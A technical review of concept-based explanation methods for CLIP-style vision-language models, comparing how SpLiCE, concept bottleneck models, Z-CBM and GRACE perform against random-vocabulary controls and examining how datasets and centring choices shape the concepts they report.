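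On CelebA, the models had to predict a person's gender from the other 39 attributes. The label-free model scored 0.53 for leakage. The method from *VLG-CBM* (2024), which gets its concept labels from an object detector, scored 0.92. Even a model trained on human annotations scored 0.41. All three predicted gender with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of at least 0.95. On CUB, with 112 concepts, leakage was only 0.01 for the label-free model and 0.02 for VLG-CBM. The number of classes may explain some of the difference, since one good direction is enough to separate two classes but not CUB's 200 species. Debole and colleagues also suspect that the longer vocabularies normally used on CUB let through more information about the classes.

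### Random phrases and shuffled labels

Leakage can also come from how the training images get their concept labels. VLG-CBM assigns each concept to particular classes and looks for it only in pictures of those classes. De Santis and colleagues replaced its CUB concepts with random words prefixed by "bird", such as "bird pizza". The prefix made the detector more likely to find a match in some pictures.

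The model came close to the accuracy of an ordinary classifier while using only one or two concepts per prediction. Suppose "bird pizza" is assigned to the cardinal class. The detector looks for it only in pictures of cardinals, where it often responds to the bird, and pictures of all other classes count as negative examples. A model trained on these labels learns to recognize cardinals under the name "bird pizza".

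When De Santis and colleagues searched for every concept in every picture instead, accuracy fell substantially for both real concepts and random phrases. The real concepts then did slightly better, but only when each prediction used few concepts.

Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, kept the real concepts but shuffled their labels among the training images, so that a picture of a tiger might get the labels of a teapot. Each label stayed as common as before, and the same labels still occurred together, but they no longer matched the images. Park then retrained each model on the shuffled labels.

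On CIFAR-100, where guessing gives 1% accuracy, the label-free model scored 64.8% with the real labels and 65.3% with shuffled ones. Shuffling the labels reduced the accuracy of a model that passes only yes-or-no concepts to its classifier from 62.0% to 1.0%, and that of Park's own model, which also uses yes-or-no concepts, from 65.5% to 1.0%. On CIFAR-10, the label-free model was almost as accurate with shuffled labels as with real ones, while the other two were at or near chance.

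The linearity problem probably explains the label-free result. A linear layer trained on shuffled labels learns fairly arbitrary directions, but 892 of them are enough to preserve most of an embedding. The published label-free method has a filter that discards concepts its first layer can't predict. Park had to switch this filter off because it would have removed every concept. The experiment therefore shows that accuracy can't be used to detect meaningless concepts, but it doesn't show that the published model's concepts are meaningless.

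Park also replaced predicted concepts with their true values, which should help a model that relies on what the concepts mean. After 50 corrections, the yes-or-no model improved from 86.8% to 89.3% on CIFAR-10, but the label-free model fell from 86.7% to 77.8%. This fits the warning in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) that leakage makes it harder to correct a model through its concepts. However, the procedure may have caused some of the drop. The label-free model uses continuous scores, so each "yes" or "no" has to be converted into a typical score first.

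### Limiting the concepts per decision

The second layer generally needs a weight on almost every concept to reproduce an arbitrary classifier from random directions. Random directions work much less well if each class may use only five concepts. By a rough calculation, combining the best five of 5,000 random directions in 512 dimensions would give a cosine similarity of only about 0.35 with a class's ideal direction.

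*VLG-CBM* therefore compares models at the same number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of nonzero weights per class in the final layer. De Santis and colleagues object that this restricts the whole vocabulary when there are few classes. With three classes and an NEC of 5, the model can use at most 15 concepts. But images of one class can differ greatly. ImageNet's pineapples, for example, include both peeled fruit and plants in a field, which need different words.

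Their alternative, the number of contributing concepts (NCC), counts concepts separately for each image. The contribution of concept i to a class is the size of its score times its weight:

uᵢ = |scoreᵢ × weightᵢ|

With the contributions sorted from largest to smallest, the count is the smallest k for which

u₁ + … + uₖ ≥ τ(u₁ + … + u_K)

where K is the number of concepts and τ is usually 0.95. NCC is the average of k over all images and classes. In the earlier example of a dog on a lawn, "dog" contributed 0.27, while "grass" and "ball" contributed 0.01 each. "Dog" covers 93% of the total, so one more concept is needed to reach 95%, and the count is 2.

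De Santis and colleagues' own method, M-CBM, was more accurate with real concepts than with random phrases at an NCC of 3 to 5, but the difference almost disappeared at 10 or more. Accuracy with 30 concepts per decision is therefore weak evidence of the vocabulary's quality, even though people could still read a list of that length.

VLG-CBM's results with "bird pizza" show that a low NCC is not enough by itself, because a model needs only one concept when the concept labels already contain the class. De Santis and colleagues also acknowledge that models with random words do far better than chance even at low NCC. The most useful figure is the performance gap between models with real concepts and models with random ones, measured at the same NCC and with the same image-labelling procedure.

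### Screening a vocabulary before training

Tapli and colleagues also propose a check that needs no trained classifier. They compute each image's similarity to every concept, standardise the scores, keep the 100 highest and convert them into shares pᵢ that add up to 1. The entropy of these shares is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

If a few concepts stand out, entropy is low. If all 100 fit equally well, it is log 100, or about 4.61. One version needs no class labels, so it could be used to compare vocabularies on an unlabelled image collection. These are its results on ImageNet100:

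| Vision-language model | GPT-3 concepts | Roman law | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAIL | 3.660 | 4.504 | 4.565 |
| CLIP | 4.479 | 4.480 | 4.555 |
| SigLIP | 4.494 | 4.534 | 4.522 |
| FLAIR | 4.545 | 4.511 | 4.565 |

With SAIL, the measure works well. An entropy of 3.660 is equivalent to an even spread over 39 concepts, and 4.504 to an even spread over 90. With CLIP, the relevant concepts and the Roman law concepts have nearly the same entropy. On CUB, Roman law even had a lower entropy with CLIP (4.422) than the human-annotated bird attributes (4.456). Tapli and colleagues conclude that the measure is reliable across models, but their figures don't support this for CLIP, the model that most concept vocabularies are meant to explain.

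They also tried using entropy to clean up a list of 75% bird attributes and 25% random words. Random words made up 17.9% of the concepts removed using entropy, compared with 13.7% of those removed at random. Both figures are puzzling, since about 25% of the concepts removed at random should be random words, so this is weak evidence that entropy can find bad entries.

### SpLiCE against a random dictionary

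SpLiCE's zero-shot test uses no trained classifier, so the linearity problem doesn't apply in the same form. The test still needs a control, because an embedding will match a large dictionary to some extent by chance. Bhalla and colleagues replaced their 15,000 word embeddings with 15,000 random vectors of the same length. The words were significantly better for zero-shot classification but often no better than the random vectors at reconstructing the original embeddings.

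Random vectors are hard to beat at reconstruction, as a rough calculation shows. Among 15,000 random vectors in 512 dimensions, the closest to any given embedding should have a cosine similarity of about 0.17 with it. The ten closest combined should reconstruct the embedding with a cosine similarity of nearly 0.5, even before SpLiCE adds the image average back. A reconstruction score is therefore informative only when compared with the score of a random dictionary with the same number of concepts.

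Some of the words' advantage in accuracy is built in, because the word atoms and the class prompts come from the same text encoder.

Suppose embeddings have three dimensions, with the prompt for "dog" at (1, 0, 0) and the prompt for "cat" at (0, 1, 0). The third dimension holds details that no word expresses. An image of a dog is at (0.4, 0.3, 0.87). A reconstruction from words might be (0.4, 0.3, 0), which has a cosine of only 0.5 with the image but is still closer to "dog" than to "cat". A reconstruction that captures only the third dimension has a cosine of 0.87 with the image but is equally similar to both prompts, so it can't be used to distinguish the classes. Text atoms tend to cover the directions that class prompts use, while random atoms spread over all directions.

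The advantage is probably not all built in, because a reconstruction from ten words can favour "dog" over "cat" only if the chosen words are, on balance, closer to the "dog" prompt. Bhalla and colleagues' random vectors remove both the geometry of text and the relevance of the words. A better control would separate the two effects by running random strings or Roman law terms through CLIP's own text encoder, which would keep the geometry but remove the relevance.

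Their retrieval results have the same ambiguity because the captions also pass through the text encoder. Words matched images with captions better than every other dictionary when explanations were short. With more than 30 concepts, a dictionary learned from images was slightly better at finding the right image for a caption.

Neither accuracy nor reconstruction depends on the names of the atoms. If someone swapped the names "tiger" and "teapot" after the decomposition, both scores would stay the same. Misnamed atoms are less of a danger for SpLiCE than for a trained bottleneck, because the text encoder fixes which vector belongs to which word.

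Bhalla and colleagues also report that SpLiCE fully recovers CLIP's zero-shot accuracy when it uses 512 concepts per image. SpLiCE scored 76.8% on CIFAR-100 and 47.4% on MIT States, compared with CLIP's 75.0% and 46.9%, and both scored 55.2% on ImageNet.

This result is almost no evidence about the words, because the embedding also has 512 dimensions. As long as the concept vectors span the space, they can reconstruct every embedding exactly, using at most 512 of them and no negative weights. Negative weights aren't needed because subtracting the average from all the concept vectors makes them add up to zero, so the opposite of any one of them is a positive combination of the others. A set of 15,000 random vectors, which point in all directions, can almost certainly reconstruct every embedding in the same way, so it could also match CLIP's accuracy at 512 concepts.

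## Measuring performance on the five datasets and later test sets

Any dictionary that spans CLIP's embedding space can match CLIP with 512 concepts per image, so the scores for lists short enough to read are the informative ones. Bhalla and colleagues report small performance losses for SpLiCE with such short lists on most datasets. Other groups have since rerun the method with different encoders and found much larger losses, especially on birds and flowers.

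### What the scores measure

Cosine reconstruction compares the rebuilt embedding with the original and needs no labels. It counts every difference between the two, including ones that no user cares about, so readers can't tell from a low score what is missing.

Zero-shot accuracy changes only when an image's predicted class changes, so it depends on which classes the model has to choose from. Reducing a photograph to the concept "dog" doesn't lower accuracy if the other classes are tractors and lamps, but it removes the detail needed to tell one breed from another.

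A probe is a linear classifier trained on labelled embeddings. Training it on the original embeddings and testing it on the rebuilt ones shows whether the reconstruction keeps the directions the classifier uses. A probe trained on the rebuilt embeddings can use any pattern that survives reconstruction, including leakage.

In retrieval, the model ranks a pool of captions by their similarity to an image, or a pool of images by their similarity to a caption. Recall at rank one is the share of queries whose true match comes first. A caption often mentions several things, so retrieval usually tests more of an image's content than classification does. Retrieval gets harder as the pool grows, so scores from pools of different sizes aren't comparable.

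Faithfulness is how often the rebuilt embedding leads to the same prediction as the original, right or wrong. This matters more than accuracy for an explanation, because an explanation of a mistaken prediction should reproduce the mistake. Recent comparisons take the measure from *Advancing Interpretability of CLIP Representations with Concept Surrogate Model*, which introduced EXPLAIN-R, a method that trains a second model to imitate CLIP using concepts. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) uses the word more strictly, for explanations that represent the model's internal computation. Different computations can give the same answer, so matching predictions isn't enough to meet that definition.

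### SpLiCE's own results

The main test was zero-shot classification on CIFAR-100, MIT States and ImageNet, using concept lists of various lengths. Bhalla and colleagues published the results as curves and describe SpLiCE's accuracy as close to CLIP's except on ImageNet, with its long species names. The cosine similarity between rebuilt and original embeddings was much less impressive. The pattern was similar with an older OpenAI encoder, a ResNet-50, and a vocabulary of 10,000 single words, but accuracy was lower throughout.

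They give exact zero-shot figures for some other tests:

| Dataset | Concepts per image | CLIP | SpLiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 20–35 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 20–35 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| STL10 (ten everyday classes) | 20–35 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| VOC2007 (objects in scenes) | 20–35 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| CelebA, gender | 5–20 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| CelebA, glasses | 5–20 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

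The paper calls the losses on the first four datasets minor. That is fair for SUN397 and STL10, but on VOC2007 the error rate more than doubles, from 8% to 17%. The paper also lists an earlier published CLIP score of 0.83 for VOC2007, which would imply no loss, but the CLIP score of 0.92 is the right baseline because it comes from the same implementation as SpLiCE's score. VOC photographs often show several kinds of object, and a short list of concepts may give too much weight to the wrong one.

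The CelebA results cover only two of the dataset's 40 attributes, and both have obvious one-word names, so the results don't show how SpLiCE would handle an attribute like eyebrow shape. Accuracy is also a poor measure for rare attributes. If one face in fifteen has glasses, a classifier that always answers "no" gets 0.93, higher than CLIP's score.

On MS-COCO, Bhalla and colleagues tested retrieval in pools of 1,024 samples and again published the results only as curves. A later rerun provides the clearest numbers for the drop in performance relative to CLIP.

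### The probe accuracies look too high

Bhalla and colleagues also trained probes on CIFAR-100 and MIT States.

| Dataset | Probe trained on | Shortest lists | Longest lists | Original embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Original embeddings | 0.96 (3 concepts) | 0.97 (117 concepts) | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | Rebuilt embeddings | 0.95 (3 concepts) | 0.95 (117 concepts) | – |
| MIT States | Original embeddings | 0.883 (4 concepts) | 0.884 (27 concepts) | 0.883 |
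| MIT States | Rebuilt embeddings | 0.883 (4 concepts) | 0.882 (27 concepts) | – |

The CIFAR-100 accuracies are much higher than other published results. If these figures are correct, three words per image preserve nearly everything a classifier needs to tell 100 classes apart. But OpenAI reported about 80% for a linear probe on its ViT-B/32, and less than 90% for its largest CLIP model. Bhalla and colleagues used a version of ViT-B/32 trained on different data, which could explain a few points of the difference but hardly 17.

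The MIT States figure is also surprising, because the same encoder gets 46.9% zero-shot and many of the dataset's adjective labels were never checked. The paper doesn't specify whether the probe had to predict the noun, the adjective or the pair.

On CIFAR-100, a classifier trained on rebuilt embeddings did slightly worse on rebuilt test embeddings than one trained on the originals. This is surprising because a classifier usually does best on the kind of data it was trained on.

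One possible explanation is that the probes got credit if the right class was among their top five guesses. Another is that the scores come from training images. The paper doesn't give enough detail to tell. Either would hide much of the loss of class information. With top-five scoring, for example, a reconstruction that doesn't clearly separate "maple" from "oak" can still put both in the top five. Until someone repeats the experiment, these tables are weak evidence that very short lists keep most class information.

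A probe's accuracy also depends on how many concepts it can draw on. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* trained probes to predict the setting of a video, such as cooking or sports, from concept weights alone. Probes trained on SpLiCE's weights reached a mean average precision of 86.1%, compared with 73.3% for GRACE, the paper's own method, but they used 633 concepts on average, compared with 28 for GRACE. SpLiCE's weights contain more information about the setting, but an explanation that depends on 633 concepts is too long to be practical to read.

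### What other groups found

The same paper reports results from rerunning SpLiCE on images using a CLIP ViT-B/32 encoder and a LAION vocabulary. The retrieval rows give recall at rank one, and all figures are percentages.

| Test | CLIP | SpLiCE | SpLiCE's faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 61.92 | 42.91 | 51.33 |
| Food101 | 80.88 | Not reported | 51.80 |
| Flowers102 | 63.39 | Not reported | 26.12 |
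| COCO, image to caption | 51.90 | 32.26 | 38.12 |
| COCO, caption to image | 47.48 | 29.92 | 38.26 |
| Flickr30k, image to caption | 67.17 | 36.43 | 40.25 |
| Flickr30k, caption to image | 63.60 | 36.83 | 40.50 |

On ImageNet, SpLiCE's rebuilt embedding leads to the same class as CLIP's original embedding for 51.33% of images and to the correct class for 42.91%. At least 8.42% of images therefore get the same wrong class from both. For these images, the decomposition has kept whatever caused CLIP's mistake, which a good explanation should do.

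On Flowers102, the prediction changes for nearly three images in four. Retrieval accuracy also drops sharply at rank one, but less so when lower ranks are included. The right COCO caption is among the top ten for 76.44% of images, compared with 90.24% for CLIP. A short list of words often seems to narrow the choice to a few captions but lack the detail needed to identify the right one.

These results aren't directly comparable with those of Bhalla and colleagues. Their CLIP baseline on ImageNet was 55.2%, so the encoders or prompts must differ. The later paper doesn't give the number of concepts per image, and using fewer would lower every SpLiCE score in the table. It also presents a competing method, so there was less reason to find SpLiCE's best settings.

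However, *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* found losses at least as large with a ResNet-50 encoder and default settings. It also tested Yamaguchi and colleagues' zero-shot concept bottleneck model (Z-CBM), which selects from millions of caption phrases.

| Dataset | CLIP | Z-CBM | SpLiCE | Share of CLIP's score SpLiCE keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.362 | 0.357 | 0.282 | 78% |
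| CIFAR-100 | 0.408 | 0.365 | 0.270 | 66% |
| ImageNet | 0.530 | 0.462 | 0.300 | 57% |
| ImageNet-100 | 0.693 | 0.585 | 0.389 | 56% |
| CUB (birds) | 0.474 | 0.189 | 0.070 | 15% |

Each score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one for 80% of the classes and one for the other 20%. The split matters for methods that train on the larger group. CLIP, Z-CBM and SpLiCE don't train on it, so their scores can be read roughly as ordinary accuracy.

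SpLiCE keeps 78% of CLIP's score on scenes but only 15% on birds. Unsuitable default settings would presumably lower the score on every dataset, so they can't be the only reason for these losses. Everyday words such as "beach" and "kitchen" help a lot in identifying a scene, but the vocabulary probably has few words that distinguish one sparrow species from another.

SpLiCE lost less accuracy on video. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* adapted it to a newer encoder, Perception Encoder, with a vocabulary of 700 verbs and nouns and about 40 concepts per clip. In matching a sentence to one of five clips, accuracy fell from 84.88% to 79.04% when the clips came from different videos, and from 37.64% to 34.60% when they came from the same video.

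The second drop is smaller in percentage points but larger as a share of the encoder's advantage over guessing, which would get 20% right in both tests. SpLiCE loses 9% of that advantage when the clips come from different videos, and 17% when they come from the same one. This again suggests that decomposition does more harm when the options are alike. In a test of recognising 157 types of action, mean average precision fell from 31.30% to 26.94%.

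The list of words may be better than the embedding rebuilt from it. In a test against people's judgments of how similar two videos are, SpLiCE's weights gave a correlation of 0.509, close to the 0.517 for the original embeddings, while the rebuilt embeddings gave only 0.447. However, the researchers compared weights between the two videos but compared embeddings with the other video's caption. Even so, the result is a reason not to dismiss a list only because the embedding rebuilt from it classifies poorly.

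SpLiCE's weights did best on whether the main objects were similar, with a correlation of 0.621, compared with 0.575 for the original embeddings and 0.586 for GRACE. They did worst on location, with a correlation of 0.437, compared with 0.563 for GRACE.

### Why low cosine similarity can go with good accuracy

Bhalla and colleagues attribute the low cosine similarity to non-semantic detail that the words in SpLiCE's vocabulary don't describe. Losing this detail wouldn't lower accuracy, because it doesn't affect which class an image belongs to.

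Alternatively, SpLiCE may also discard meaningful content that the tests didn't measure. Telling a tiger from a bicycle doesn't require knowing the tiger's age, its posture or the number of trees behind it. If the vocabulary can't express these details, cosine similarity falls while accuracy on CIFAR-100 stays high, as it would if the missing part were noise.

The two explanations make different predictions for tests with very similar classes. Suppose the prompt for "red-breasted merganser" is at (0.8, 0.6), the prompt for "mallard" is at (0.8, −0.6), and the closest word in the vocabulary is "duck", at (1, 0). A photograph of a merganser at (0.9, 0.44) becomes (1, 0) after decomposition. The rebuilt embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the original, but it is equally close to both prompts, so the model can no longer tell the species apart. Adding "tractor" and "lamp" as classes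 would not add to the confusion, since "duck" is enough to rule them out.

SpLiCE's very low score on CUB shows that it discards semantic content as well as non-semantic detail. If it discarded only non-semantic detail, it should do about as well as CLIP on birds. Bhalla and colleagues' explanation can therefore account for at most part of the low cosine similarity.

Content can be lost because the vocabulary lacks the right words or because of the decomposition method. The faithfulness scores in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* help to separate these causes, because GRACE was run with both a LAION vocabulary and one from captions of ImageNet pictures.

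| Dataset | SpLiCE, LAION words | GRACE, LAION words | GRACE, ImageNet caption words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 51.33 | 59.87 | 60.15 |
| Food101 | 51.80 | 64.84 | 66.83 |
| Flowers102 | 26.12 | 31.92 | 41.78 |

For food, changing the method adds 13 points and changing the vocabulary adds 2. For flowers, changing the method adds 6 points and changing the vocabulary adds 10. Vocabulary therefore seems to be the larger problem for flowers, but not for food or ImageNet as a whole. When GRACE also learned from captions, changing the vocabulary added only about 4 points for flowers.

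The mismatch between image and text embeddings also causes error. Before rebuilding an image or video embedding, GRACE rotates all the word embeddings together, which leaves the similarities between words unchanged. In the video-matching task, adding a learned rotation raised faithfulness from 67.08% to 77.86% with the same 700 words, so the improvement can't come from better vocabulary coverage. The rotation also lowered the correlation between the concept weights and people's similarity judgments from 0.539 to 0.510.

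To find out how much of the missing part is non-semantic, a researcher could photograph many objects, each under several kinds of lighting, and subtract each rebuilt embedding from the original. The remainders should be most alike for photographs with the same lighting if they are mostly non-semantic, and for photographs of the same object if they are mostly semantic. The researcher could also train a classifier on the remainders alone. If it could predict a bird's species or the number of people in a picture, the remainders must contain more than noise.

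### Z-CBM on twelve datasets

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested Z-CBM on a wider range of subjects, using OpenAI's ViT-B/32. They also trained a linear classifier on each dataset's original embeddings, then applied Z-CBM to that classifier. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | CLIP, zero-shot | Z-CBM, zero-shot | CLIP, trained classifier | Z-CBM, trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
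| Aircraft | 18.93 | 19.00 | 45.06 | 44.80 |
| Caltech-101 | 24.50 | 25.42 | 95.70 | 95.50 |
| Satellite images | 35.54 | 36.12 | 92.99 | 91.22 |
| Textures | 43.24 | 43.86 | 74.84 | 73.94 |
| Birds | 51.80 | 51.75 | 72.72 | 71.67 |
| Human actions | 59.48 | 61.49 | 83.14 | 82.37 |
| Cars | 60.38 | 58.87 | 79.75 | 78.09 |
| Scenes | 61.21 | 62.89 | 65.20 | 65.53 |
| ImageNet | 61.88 | 62.70 | 68.54 | 67.99 |
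| Flowers | 63.41 | 63.78 | 94.02 | 93.28 |
| Food | 78.61 | 82.44 | 87.06 | 86.73 |
| Pets | 85.77 | 85.95 | 88.72 | 88.58 |

Two of the zero-shot figures look wrong. CLIP's 24.50% on Caltech-101 is far below the 90% that Bhalla and colleagues measured with a similar encoder, so the class names or their order may be wrong. Z-CBM's 82.44% on food doesn't fit the paper's own average of 54.28% over the 12 datasets, which implies about 79.5% on food.

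Apart from these, Z-CBM stays within about two points of CLIP on every dataset. Its largest deficit is 1.5 points, on cars, and it roughly matches CLIP on birds.

Z-CBM performs much better than SpLiCE, but it uses more than 200 concepts per image. With that many, it can rebuild most of a 512-number embedding whether or not the concepts describe the image. Its close match to CLIP is therefore weak evidence of how well a list short enough to read would perform.

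Yamaguchi and colleagues say Z-CBM slightly outperforms CLIP because its rebuilt embeddings are closer than the original image embeddings to the text embeddings of the class names. By their measure, the distance is about half as large. The gains don't carry over to all stronger encoders. On ImageNet, Z-CBM adds 0.8 points with ViT-B/32 but loses 0.8 with OpenCLIP's ViT-G/14 and 0.5 with DFN's ViT-H/14.

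### Aircraft, satellites, birds and medicine

The low zero-shot scores on aircraft and satellite images come from CLIP rather than from the concepts. A trained classifier gets 92.99% on the satellite images, so the embeddings separate the kinds of land well, but the text embeddings of the class names don't align well with the matching images. A general vocabulary probably has the same weakness on these datasets, because its atoms come from the same text encoder.

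The concepts may also fit satellite images less well than other pictures. Yamaguchi and colleagues used CLIP to measure the similarity between images and their top ten concepts for four methods, and each method scored lowest on satellite images. Z-CBM scored 0.746 on them, compared with 0.810 on birds. But CLIP classifies satellite images poorly, so its similarity scores for them are questionable, and people would have to check whether the phrases are really worse.

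The results on birds conflict. Yamaguchi and colleagues report 51.75% for Z-CBM, almost the same as CLIP, but *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* reports 0.189 for Z-CBM and 0.474 for CLIP. The encoder may be part of the reason, because ResNet-50 embeddings have 1,024 dimensions instead of 512, so a few hundred phrases cover less of the space. The phrase list could also matter, since removing class names is optional in Z-CBM and captions from photo-sharing sites contain many bird names. A rerun with ViT-B/32 embeddings and no species names in the list would show how much each contributes.

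Yamaguchi and colleagues also compared Z-CBM's concepts with human annotations of birds, which is a more direct test than classification. Given the dataset's 312 attributes as a vocabulary, Z-CBM identified concepts with 60.49% accuracy, compared with 71.61% for a bottleneck model trained on the annotations. The result shows some ability to pick out the right details without training, but only when Z-CBM is given a specialist vocabulary.

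None of these evaluations includes medical images. A zero-shot test on X-rays or blood cells could easily mislead. If CLIP's text encoder handles the class names badly, CLIP's accuracy will be low, and a useless list of concepts could match it. It would be more informative to train a classifier on the original embeddings, as Yamaguchi and colleagues did for satellite images, and measure how much accuracy it loses on embeddings rebuilt from 10 to 30 concepts.

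## How the choice of dataset changes which concepts appear

A fixed vocabulary makes datasets easier to compare, but the explanations still depend on data. Two collections of camel photographs can produce different concepts because the photographs differ, because the researcher centred their embeddings on different averages, or because the researcher took the words from different sets of captions. Only the first cause is informative about the collections themselves.

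### Where data gets in

With everything else fixed, SpLiCE gives a photograph the same list of words whichever dataset it belongs to, so switching datasets changes only the word totals across the dataset.

The corpus used to build a vocabulary determines which words it can contain. For example, one vocabulary drawn from web captions includes "Benefit", the cosmetics brand in the face powder pictures, but people describing everyday scenes for MS-COCO would rarely write that word.

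A dataset can also affect which concepts appear when researchers use it to shorten a general list. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, started with about 13,000 frequent words from MS-COCO captions. They pruned these to 1,500, then kept the 150 to 300 to which a model responded most strongly, on average, across a dataset. The shorter list makes their search for explanations feasible, but selecting words by average response can drop a word that matters in only a few pictures.

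The penalty λ may also explain some of the differences, because Bhalla and colleagues used slightly different values on different datasets. A weak concept could therefore disappear from one dataset's results because λ was higher there.

SpLiCE uses MS-COCO in three ways. It centres every image by subtracting the average of MS-COCO's training images, takes its alternative vocabulary from the captions, and uses the pictures to test retrieval and agreement with human captions. MS-COCO is the only one of the five main datasets centred on an average from its own collection, so good results on it don't show how well the method works on images that look very different from those used to compute the average.

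### What a different centring set does

Subtracting the same vector from every image preserves the differences between images but changes the baseline against which the decomposition describes each one. Suppose "face" is at (1, 0), "glasses" is at (0, 1), and a portrait of someone in glasses is at (0.96, 0.28) before centring.

| Source of the average | Average | Portrait after centring and scaling | "face" (λ = 0.2) | "glasses" (λ = 0.2) |
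|---|---|---|---|---|
| General photographs | (0.48, 0.04) | (0.89, 0.45) | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Portraits | (0.86, 0.08) | (0.45, 0.89) | 0.25 | 0.69 |

Both lists are reasonable. The one made with the general average describes the picture, while the one made with the portrait average shows how it differs from other portraits, which may be more useful for CelebA. But someone comparing CelebA with a set of street scenes should use the same average for both. With separate averages, "face" could nearly disappear from CelebA's concepts because every picture in that dataset shows a face.

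Canizales and colleagues subtract the average embedding of each dataset they study. For EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, this removes the overhead view that all the images share. Subtracting MS-COCO's average instead would leave that view in, and a phrase like "aerial view" might then take up part of every explanation.

MS-COCO's average embedding decomposes into words about photography, so Bhalla and colleagues concluded that centring removes little besides information about the modality. But decomposing an average can miss concepts that occur in a minority of images. If "dog" has a weight of 0.4 in 12% of the images and zero in the rest, its average weight is 0.048, and a penalty of 0.2 would probably remove it.

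They also compared centring with no centring, but did not compare different centring sets, so it is unclear how much the published concepts depend on MS-COCO.

### Building a concept histogram

A concept histogram summarises the decompositions of a whole class or dataset. The researcher decomposes every image with the same vocabulary, averages and penalty, then computes one of two figures for each concept:

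frequency = images in which the concept has a nonzero weight / all images

weight share = total weight of the concept / total weight of all concepts

Weight share and frequency can rank concepts differently. Suppose that, in 100 pictures, "swimwear" has a weight of 0.5 in 10 of them and "smile" has a weight of 0.1 in 50. Each concept's weights add up to 5, so the two have the same weight share, but their frequencies are 10% and 50%. Bhalla and colleagues plot relative weights for ImageNet classes and call the leading concepts the "most common", but these may not be the most frequent.

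Decomposing the average embedding of a class would be faster, but it would lose minority concepts in the same way as the MS-COCO check.

One class's histogram can't show whether a concept distinguishes that class from others, because a concept like "grass" might be common in pictures of every animal, so it helps to compare classes. Bhalla and colleagues compared the weights of "swimwear", "bra", "trunks" and "underwear" in CIFAR-100's images of women and men. These concepts were much more likely to appear for women, even though trunks are men's swimwear. The only clothing concepts among the top 50 for men were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel".

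### Facts about the pictures and facts about the model

| Class | Concept | What inspection found | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman (CIFAR-100) | "swimwear", "bra" | At least 70 of 600 pictures show bikinis, underwear or partial undress | Images |
| Monarch butterfly (ImageNet) | "lilac flowers" | Nearly half of the validation images have purple flowers | Images |
| Camel (CIFAR-100) | "desert" | No published count | Probably images |
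| Kimono (ImageNet) | "doll" | All the pictures show real people | Encoder or vocabulary |

The 70 pictures of women are 12% of the class, so a concept can reach the top ten even if most pictures don't show it. The count confirms that the class contains many such pictures, but not that SpLiCE gave the concept to those pictures. Suppose SpLiCE gave "swimwear" to 100 pictures, and only 60 of them showed any. The other 40 would reveal an association in the encoder, and the class total would mix that association with what the pictures show. Separating the two requires inspecting a sample of pictures that received the concept and a sample that didn't.

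"Desert" needs this check more. It was more common for camels than for kangaroos, which Bhalla and colleagues attribute to camels being pictured in the desert more often. That is very plausible, but an encoder trained on many captions about camels in deserts might also add "desert" to a picture of a camel in a zoo. At 32 by 32 pixels, a sandy enclosure would also look much like a desert.

"Doll" was the seventh most common concept for kimonos, and the pictures can't explain this. Bhalla and colleagues suggest a bias in CLIP or in the captions it was trained on. The vocabulary could also be the cause, if "doll" was the closest available word for an elaborate traditional costume. If adding more specific phrases and decomposing the pictures again made "doll" disappear, the vocabulary was probably the cause.

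Canizales and colleagues found an even clearer mismatch when they looked for small sets of concepts that were enough to preserve a model's prediction. For satellite images of annual crops, the five explanations that applied to the most images included "fairy" and "coal". The model was a zero-shot CLIP with a vocabulary of only 150 words, so the encoder, the small vocabulary, or both may have caused the mismatch.

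Omissions are harder to notice because checking only the concepts at the top of a histogram doesn't reveal them. If a third of the camel pictures included a rider but "rider" never appeared, the encoder might not have captured the person, the vocabulary might lack the word, or the penalty might have removed it. Comparing the concepts with independent labels, such as MS-COCO's object categories, could reveal such omissions.

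### Nouns crowd out adjectives

Most of the concepts in SpLiCE's output are nouns, which may partly reflect its vocabulary. If 70% of the entries are nouns, a random selection would also be about 70% nouns, so the right baseline is the share of nouns in the vocabulary.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that nouns already imply their adjectives. This can't explain a lack of adjectives among the concepts for MIT States, where "branch" doesn't imply "mossy".

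Suppose a picture of a mossy branch has a dot product of 0.5 with "branch" and 0.18 with "mossy", and the two words are unrelated. With λ = 0.2, the decomposition contains "branch" with a weight of 0.3 and leaves out "mossy". Mossy, bare and broken branches could then all have the same histogram. A reader might conclude that CLIP ignores the state of the branch, when the penalty removed it. The state may also appear as a noun, such as "moss", and a count by part of speech would then miss it.

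One remedy is to subtract the average embedding of all the branch pictures from the embedding of each one. This removes what the pictures have in common, so the state makes up a larger part of what is left. The method requires the noun labels, so it is better for testing what the encoder represents than for describing unlabelled images.

### Tracking change within a dataset

If the encoder, vocabulary, averages and penalty stay the same, any difference in the concepts between parts of one dataset must come from the images. Bhalla and colleagues tried this on Stanford Cars, which has photographs of cars from 1991 to 2012 labelled by year. They plotted the weight shares of "convertible" and "yellow" for each year beside the true percentages of convertibles and yellow cars. The curves generally matched closely and showed a rise in brightly coloured sports cars in the early 2000s.

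A concept's weight share is its total weight divided by the total weight of all concepts, so a share of 2% for "yellow" does not mean that 2% of the cars are yellow. The share can also fall even if the cars stay the same. For example, if "yellow" has a total weight of 4 out of 80, its share is 5%, but if busier backgrounds raise the overall total to 100, its share falls to 4%. The test also covers only two concepts, both easy to see and name.

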